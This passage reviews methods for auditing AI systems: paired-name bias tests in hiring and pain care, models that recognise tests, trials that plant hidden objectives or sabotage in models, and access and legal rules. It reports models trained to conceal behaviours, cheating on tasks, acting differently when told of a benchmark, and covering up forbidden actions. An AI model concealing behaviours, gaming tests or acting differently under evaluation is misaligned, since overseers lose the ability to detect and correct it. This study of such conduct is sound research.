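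For the hiring ratings, the standard error was 0.023 points on the five-point scale, so the smallest effect a single comparison could reliably detect was 0.064 points. If only one of the 36 effects were real, it would have to lie about 3.20 standard errors from zero to remain significant after the correction for multiple comparisons, which raises that minimum to about 0.093. The test could therefore have missed an effect as large as the 0.090-point advantage Lukk had found for Black applicants in aid ratings. In hiring, Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher than White-coded ones, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this could be a small, consistent advantage.

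They put more weight on equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a size chosen beforehand. For rankings, they chose 0.067 of a position, the largest penalty in Lukk's results. The original hiring data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size, so they added 3,000 ranking requests. The combined data ruled out any penalty for Black-coded names larger than 0.052 of a position. For lending and triage, the detection floors were 0.132 and 0.232, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported could have gone unnoticed.

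Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test their analysis. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated 0.10 as 0.08 and 0.05 as 0.03, but neither of these two estimates was distinguishable from zero. The check doesn't test whether the model associates the names with race. Without that association, the audit will find no difference, even if the model would treat applicants differently when their race is stated.

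The order of the applications had a clearer effect than any name. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 of a position. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings, although the data aren't sufficient to establish that the order effect is larger. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order so that every group came first equally often, whereas an auditor who always listed the White applicant first would have mistaken the order effect for racial bias.

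Such a mistake arose in one of their own checks. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black-coded names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule that assigned names to profiles had accidentally given those names weaker applications. Under the original wording, these applications had an average rating of 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White-coded names. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the effect to 0.01.

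### Why both hiring audits can be sound

Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 points. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test of yes-or-no hiring decisions, the five models together favoured White-coded names by 0.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

The second audit was far too small to check the first one's result for Qwen. Twelve profiles with ten names per race give 120 decisions per group for each model, so one decision is 0.83 points and a gap of 1.04 points would be about one extra yes. The five models together made 600 decisions per group, so the reported 0.2 points is also about one decision. If only Qwen had a gap and it was 1.04 points, the five-model average would be about 0.2 points in favour of Black-coded names, which is at the edge of the reported interval.

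The choice of profiles probably matters even more. Names can change only borderline decisions, and 12 profiles may include few of those. The detection floor was 0.47 points, which is low for 600 decisions per group, because names hardly ever changed the answer on these profiles. The gap among applicants in general could still be larger than 0.47 points. Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of candidate and job, and Qwen changed its answer in 5.6% of their pairs.

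The prompts also differed. Gao and colleagues gave the model a role and a job advertisement, while Vohra and Ravikiran used a short instruction to decide whether to shortlist an application. Neither result necessarily applies to the other prompt, or to a commercial screener with its own instructions and cut-offs. In both audits, recent models showed no general preference for White-coded names. In the ratings, four of the five models leaned towards Black-coded names, as did most of the later models in the larger audit.

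The result can also depend on how the auditor measures a difference. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine measures to one candidate-ranking system. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within their limits, but measures of ranking quality and of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results. One of these came from the neutral baseline, which contained no demographic detail that could have caused it.

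A null result can also come from a screener that judges qualifications poorly. One that accepts everyone, for example, shows no gap. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An auditor should therefore also submit résumés that differ in quality and check that the stronger ones do better.

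### The same design in medicine

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used paired tests to look for a well-documented bias among doctors in the United States, who give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to White patients. They described patients to 17 models in 24 configurations, changing only the race and sex or the name, and compared each version with a description of a White man who had the same symptoms. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids.

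A pilot study showed that the wording of a case can make an audit useless. The descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. Copied ratings could reveal little about bias in how the models assess pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with observed behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

In the larger of the two main studies, none of the 1,386 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Young and Matthews corrected within each model instead, six differences remained significant, all higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. On 50 cases written by a clinician, every difference in pain rating was below a fifth of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the smaller study, which used six cases, the data couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage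 points.

They also measured how often each model changed its answer when given the same prompt again, which they call the noise floor. The 14-billion-weight Ministral 3, for example, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of repeated requests, and in 18.8% of requests where the patient's stated identity changed. Without the noise floor, an auditor might have concluded that race or sex altered nearly one decision in five.

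An audit can also produce a false finding when a model responds unusually to a single name. When the prompts identified patients only by name, Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the audit's two White male names. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 higher than the other White male name, Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews didn't formally test the difference between the two names, but an audit with Greg Baker as its only reference could have reported a bias against White men.

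Differences between models were far larger than any difference between patients. For the White male reference patient, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% for Gemma 3 to 93% for Llama 3.2. A second copy of Gemma 3, with the same weights but run at higher numerical precision through a commercial service, recommended the high dose 31% of the time, compared with 6% for the local copy. The software and the prompt template also differed, so precision may not be the cause. A hospital would have learned little about one copy's dose recommendations from an audit of the other.

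### Models that recognise a test

Paired tests rely on the model treating test inputs like real ones. To see whether models could tell the two apart, Vohra and Ravikiran showed them requests they had received earlier and asked what each was probably for. When a request contained four applications that were identical except for the names, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time. Without the list, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

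The list inflated the figures for less obvious tests. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some ranking tests by combining names with applications of different quality. With the list, the models labeled 70% of these requests as fairness tests, but they also labeled 74% of similar requests with no demographic contrast that way. Without the list, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests and none of the requests that contained a single application.

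The models gave equal ranks to all four applications in every obvious test. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties, so the equal ranks don't show that the models recognised the test and hid a preference. An obvious test of this kind can't reveal a preference either way. The disguised rankings are more informative, and in hiring they ruled out all but a small penalty for Black-coded names. It is therefore unlikely that the models concealed a large penalty there because they recognised the obvious test.

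In other kinds of tests, it is becoming harder to keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already acknowledged that such awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra show. Those tests look for misconduct by the model, and awareness of being tested may affect hiring decisions less.

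There is some direct evidence that knowing about a test can change a model's behaviour. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative, and the comparison used only one task. The experiment measured the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model working it out itself.

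An auditor of the résumé screener can reduce the risk by sending the two halves of each pair as separate requests, in the format the employer's system uses. This would make the test harder to recognise, but an audit that varies only names would still miss a rare trigger such as the small town.

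## Auditing trials on models with hidden behaviours

Auditors can't design a paired test for a behaviour they don't know about, such as a model's reaction to one small town, so they first need a way to find it. Researchers compare tools for this by training a known behaviour into a model and asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it. They give different groups of investigators different tools and count how often each group names the behaviour. The method resembles a planted-cue experiment, except that the researchers plant a disposition that may appear in only some conversations. They usually also train the model not to admit the behaviour, because otherwise investigators could simply ask about it.

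### The model with 52 secret preferences

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential trial of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during the later stages of training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer. Some of these preferences were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as answers that avoid recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this.

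Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the task once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search data and use tools that read its internals. The agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

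Success depended heavily on the training data, even when it seemed to come from examining the model's internals. One of the agent's tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of "features", each with a short description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The tool may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search for the documents that revealed the hidden behaviour.

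In a new trial by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an ordinary search often sufficed. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all of the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

An outside auditor seldom has any training data. The main purpose of the new trial was to test a tool for this situation, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation h into a text description, and a second tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

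‖h − reconstruction(description)‖²

as small as possible, so a description should improve as it captures more of what the activation contains. Without any training data, agents with this tool found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools that read internals. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got chocolate, and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

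That is a real gain, but the agents still failed more than five times out of six. The tool helped them find the motive that connected the odd behaviours, but not many more of the behaviours themselves. The results also depended on which layer the activations came from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Some descriptions contain false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across many tokens and check them by other means.

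### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A tool that works on one model might not work on another. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues built to test this, has 56 models, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. For example, one model always flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, in the role of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

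Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of training it in with two ways of training the model to hide it. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models confessed to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues collected these confessions, rewrote them to remove the admission, and trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and these models confessed less.

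The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 configurations, it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each target, for a total of 896 per configuration.

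| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | The target continues many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | The target writes the user's next message in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | The target continues many varied answers whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three, one prompt at a time | The investigator writes each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
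| Petri | Supplies the 50 most worrying conversations from an earlier automated test | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are automated versions of techniques that did not help the investigator when it had to write the prompts itself. In the automated versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. None of this requires the target's weights, but an outsider would need more control over the input format than an ordinary chat service gives. Text completion leaves out the usual user and assistant markers, and user sampling makes the target write the user's side of the conversation.

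Five of the tools read or altered activations. Two were honesty steering and a sparse autoencoder. A third steered the target towards the answers it gives when its first words are a confession. The fourth, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

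The usefulness of these five tools varied with how the target model was trained. On models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

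Some tools had large effects on single behaviours that don't show in the averages. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the version trained on documents and rewritten answers, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features gave it the idea of asking about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle, and in 15 with automated text completion or prefilling. None of the activation-based tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Automated user sampling did, because the target kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the behaviour had been trained in.

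### From evidence to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether the tools' outputs contained useful evidence, without involving the investigator. Some tools did well on this check but didn't raise the success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the investigator didn't make full use of its tools. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it without automation. When it could set the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

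A tool could also draw the investigator away from methods that worked. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these attempts it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised on its own. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Across the four models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri and 17 without. For the models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 with Petri and 60 without. Honesty steering was worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

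Even with good evidence, the investigator could still fail to identify the hidden behaviour. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a strong hint to someone who already knows the answer, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, when Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, the investigator mistook this for flattery.

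Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might close much of this gap. The ranking of the tools is therefore less certain than the observation that a tool has to be tested with the investigator who will use it.

### How the training method affects the result

The 58.0% for automated text completion is an average of very different results. On models trained on documents, the rate was 86.6% with rewritten answers and 82.6% with KTO. Since all four groups are the same size, the rate on models trained on conversations must have averaged about 31%. The difference probably arises because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will write more such documents when given raw text to continue. Few developers would have trained a model on descriptions of a fault they didn't know it had, so the higher rates may not carry over to unknown faults.

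The KTO models trained on conversations were the hardest targets. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If real hidden behaviours are more like the ones in these models, AuditBench gives little reason to prefer any of the tools.

Training can also damage a model in ways that distort the comparison. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models from an earlier trial called Pando, each of which used a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and at least one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. A trial on such a model makes conversation look less useful than it would be with a normal chatbot.

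Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on the same rules by a gentler method, which contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. They then had an agent infer each rule using nine interpretability tools. The logit lens improved most on models that had recovered most of their general knowledge and conversational ability. In a second set of 19 models, its success also correlated strongly with the models' general knowledge (0.76). These are correlations, but they suggest that a tool can fail in a trial because the target model is damaged.

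The bias can also go the other way, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. This may make a planted behaviour easier to find by examining the model's internals than one that emerged gradually from varied training. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limits of AuditBench.

### What these trials do not test

All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses. The success rates therefore don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a trial of Anthropic's own audit. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. But nobody had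 trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and two benign models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The trials also provide little evidence about behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* looked for these in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain a short program that picks a random number, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the experimenters renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They collected many such edits, including some that didn't change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the effect of each edit, either from the conversation alone or with a tool that read activations.

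Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped in trials with planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Where an edit did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the cause in 0.6% of cases. The task differs from an audit, since the behaviour was already visible and only its cause was in question. The result is still evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

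AuditBench also does not test methods that explain single outputs from gradients. Its internal tools read or alter activations, and none computes a gradient attribution or an influence function. In the trial on the Oxford documents, agents searched the training data by content and did not rank it by influence. Adebayo and colleagues did give people attribution maps and influential training examples, with disappointing results, but for image classifiers. The white-box tools' poor results and occasional successes in AuditBench are therefore not evidence about gradient-based explanation.

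### Using gradients to bring a behaviour out

Gradients can help an auditor even when they are not used for explanation. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, updating only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. They observe the effect of this training directly, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of a change in training. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need less adjustment to show it everywhere.

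After a fixed number of steps, usually 100, another language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The measure is

R = (score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

An R close to 1 means the small adjustment was almost as effective as the full one. The auditor compares R with its value for a model believed to be clean, or for other behaviours in the same model. The fraction must not be so small that no model learns anything, or so large that every model learns the behaviour.

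Kane and colleagues first trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One, for instance, ignored clear dangers in the user's plans. Ten methods of eliciting the behaviour without that prompt, such as fixing the first words of the answer, failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five. The method also separated seven smaller AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly.

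Similar differences appeared for behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, though an earlier search needed a great many prompts to discover this. Training 5% of the weights gave an R of 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. This comparison is only suggestive, because developers train models specifically against outbursts and drug advice, which might make these behaviours harder to teach to any model. Comparing different models on the same behaviour avoids this problem. Training 15% to 25% of Gemma 3's weights made it express about as much distress as training all of them. This was not true of two other models, which don't normally express distress.

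The auditor has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it. For the résumé screener, the auditor could write examples in which it rejects applicants because of where they live. If the screener learned this unusually fast, it might already have such a rule, but the auditor still wouldn't know which town triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method needs weights that the auditor can train, although companies that let customers fine-tune their models could offer a restricted version without releasing the weights.

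### Why developers still invest in reading internals

AuditBench seems to favour putting effort into better prompts. Anthropic's interpretability team is nevertheless putting more into tools that read activations, while giving up some of its older ambition to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving problems directly.

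Lindsey's main argument is that black-box methods, which rely on reading what a model writes, will catch less if more of the model's work doesn't appear in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AuditBench can't settle whether Lindsey is right, because its behaviours all show up in what the models write once someone asks the right question.

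Anthropic also investigates incidents in which its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, to find out what in the context led to this behaviour. Investigators have a particular transcript to examine and can test a suggested cause by changing the prompt and running the model again. Anthropic now also monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

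## What access auditors get and what the law asks of explanations

Anthropic's researchers can read the activations of Claude models because the company has the weights. Outside auditors usually see only outputs, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough for a serious audit.

### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can show that a model fails by finding one input that makes it fail, but no finite number of good answers proves that it never will. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a screening tool refuses to rank applicants by race, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and another product built on the same model might lack the filter. When a test does find a fault, the outputs reveal little about the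 cause. Developers usually respond by training the model on the failed examples, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

Gradients help most with finding attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A gradient shows which changes to an input would push the output towards failure, so a program can search in that direction instead of guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers and programs that search through natural sentences are unlikely to try them.

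White-box access could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. In one of Casper and colleagues' examples, an auditor suspects that a model panders to users' politics. If a probe (a classifier trained on the model's activations) can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, this is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed answers. The equivalent for the résumé screener would be a probe that can't recover the applicant's sex, which is unlikely when a language model has just read a first name. A successful probe would show only that the information is present, not that the screener uses it, and a failed probe might just be too weak to find it.

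The claim that gradients give better explanations of single decisions is less convincing. Casper and colleagues are right that output-only explanations often mislead, but the same impossibility theorem applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP. Occlusion was also a better guide to failures than integrated gradients in Chen and Besenk's tests.

Fine-tuning reveals abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out what it might do if the weights leaked or a customer trained it further.

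The evidence best supports giving auditors documentation and training data. For instance, an auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers during training can test for biases the group may have passed on. The developer's code can save auditors weeks of work, and the developer's internal test results show where more testing would add most. Training data can be even more useful. In the trial on the model with 52 secret preferences, searching the first-stage training data worked far better than examining the model's internals.

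### The case for outputs as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to the trained model. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself. An auditor needs access to the trained model to determine how the system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

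Cen and Alur also see advantages in black-box access. It reveals little about trade secrets and lets an auditor test situations that haven't yet occurred. One standard test can work for systems with different designs, and it still works after a developer replaces the model. Human recruiters could fake their decisions during an audit, but Cen and Alur consider the results of a black-box test "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was taking a benchmark, and a company can change its model after an audit. Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as a problem for future work.

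Outputs also don't show what developers intended, which often matters in US law. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. This amplified emotional posts, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an audit of the formula might have made the company justify it sooner.

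Both papers accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want white-box access and documentation whenever an audit has to be rigorous. Cen and Alur reply that auditors often don't need the whole training pipeline, and that large-scale audits can't be tailored to every system. Outputs on a representative sample are enough to answer a question about rates, such as whether a screener favours one group. The argument for more access is stronger when the auditor wants to find the cause of a fault or a trigger that nobody has thought to test, although no white-box tool yet finds either reliably.

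### What outsiders can get

As far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information in January 2024, outside audits of leading models had been black-box, with limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar situation in December 2025. Many services don't even return log-probabilities.

| Access | What it permits | Who has it for a closed model | Who has it for an open-weight model |
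|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Behavioural and paired tests, occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Any customer | Anyone |
| Token probabilities | The same tests with fewer runs, forecasts of rare failures | Customers of some services | Anyone |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Tests of what further training brings out | Customers, if the company offers it | Anyone, on their own hardware |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Gradient attribution, gradient-guided attacks, probing | The developer, rarely anyone else | Anyone |
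| Weights and training data | Influence functions | The developer | Anyone, if the maker publishes the data |
| Documentation and internal test results | Better-chosen tests, checks on how the developer worked | The developer, which may share a selection | Whoever reads what the maker publishes |

Open weights aren't enough to audit a particular employer's system. The employer may have fine-tuned the model on its own hiring decisions, and will have written instructions for it. An auditor can't download the fine-tuned weights or the instructions, and an attribution computed on the public version may be wrong for the employer's version.

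However, open-weight models can help with audits of closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by gradient search on open models.

### White-box access without the weights

Developers worry that wider access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A developer could run gradient calculations on its own servers at the auditor's request and return only the results. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real model and data. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, which already bind financial auditors in the United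 States, would add legal protection.

A remote service would have to restrict what it returns, because some results reveal the weights. If a layer multiplies 4,000 input numbers per token by fixed weights, an auditor can solve for every weight using the layer's inputs and outputs for about 4,000 sufficiently varied tokens. Eight texts of 512 tokens would contain that many. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such a service comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

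Developers also have reasons to refuse access, since a thorough audit might expose poor performance or create legal liability. While lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the assertion unsubstantiated and worry that regulators will adopt today's black-box audits as the standard.

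### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR. A right "to obtain an explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding as the articles are. They expected that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the matter.

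In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

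Under this judgment, an explanation has to be faithful as well as plausible, but it doesn't have to come from gradients. The company can find out how different data would have changed a decision by altering one entry in the application and running the system again.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to fully automated ones. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of such a system, so it could apply even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the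 main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't prescribe a method for producing them. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer that screens applicants with a closed model may have no more access to that model than any other customer. It would then have to base its explanation to a rejected applicant on the model's outputs, including any reasons the model gives for them, or on the supplier's documentation.

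It is unclear whether applicants can rely on Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties attached to them. The new date for hiring tools is 2 December 2027, but the general date is unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet.

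The amended act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk chapter starts to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, the exemption covers Article 86, so a private employer's existing screener could remain exempt from that article for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

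### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Enforcement of the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026 for makers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and many screeners, according to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Article 92 of the act lets the European Commission evaluate a model to determine whether the company complies, if its documents are insufficient to establish this, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can fine a company that refuses access.

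Article 92 could give outside experts far more access than most auditors get now, but it mentions neither gradients nor training data. The phrase "technical means" might well include calculations on the weights, though a company could contest that reading.

The evaluation power also applies to the model, not the employer's screener. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system only if the same corporate group makes both it and the underlying model. If another company built the screener, national authorities supervise it. Under the amended act, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain information and documentation about the screener through those authorities when they need it for their work.

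### Group rates in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires no explanation of individual decisions. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor reports selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with an impact ratio, which divides a group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate.

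These figures describe the tool's general behaviour, but they can still miss discrimination. In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to about 92% of White-coded names and 90% of Black-coded ones. The impact ratio would be 0.98, which looks harmless, although the model rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often.

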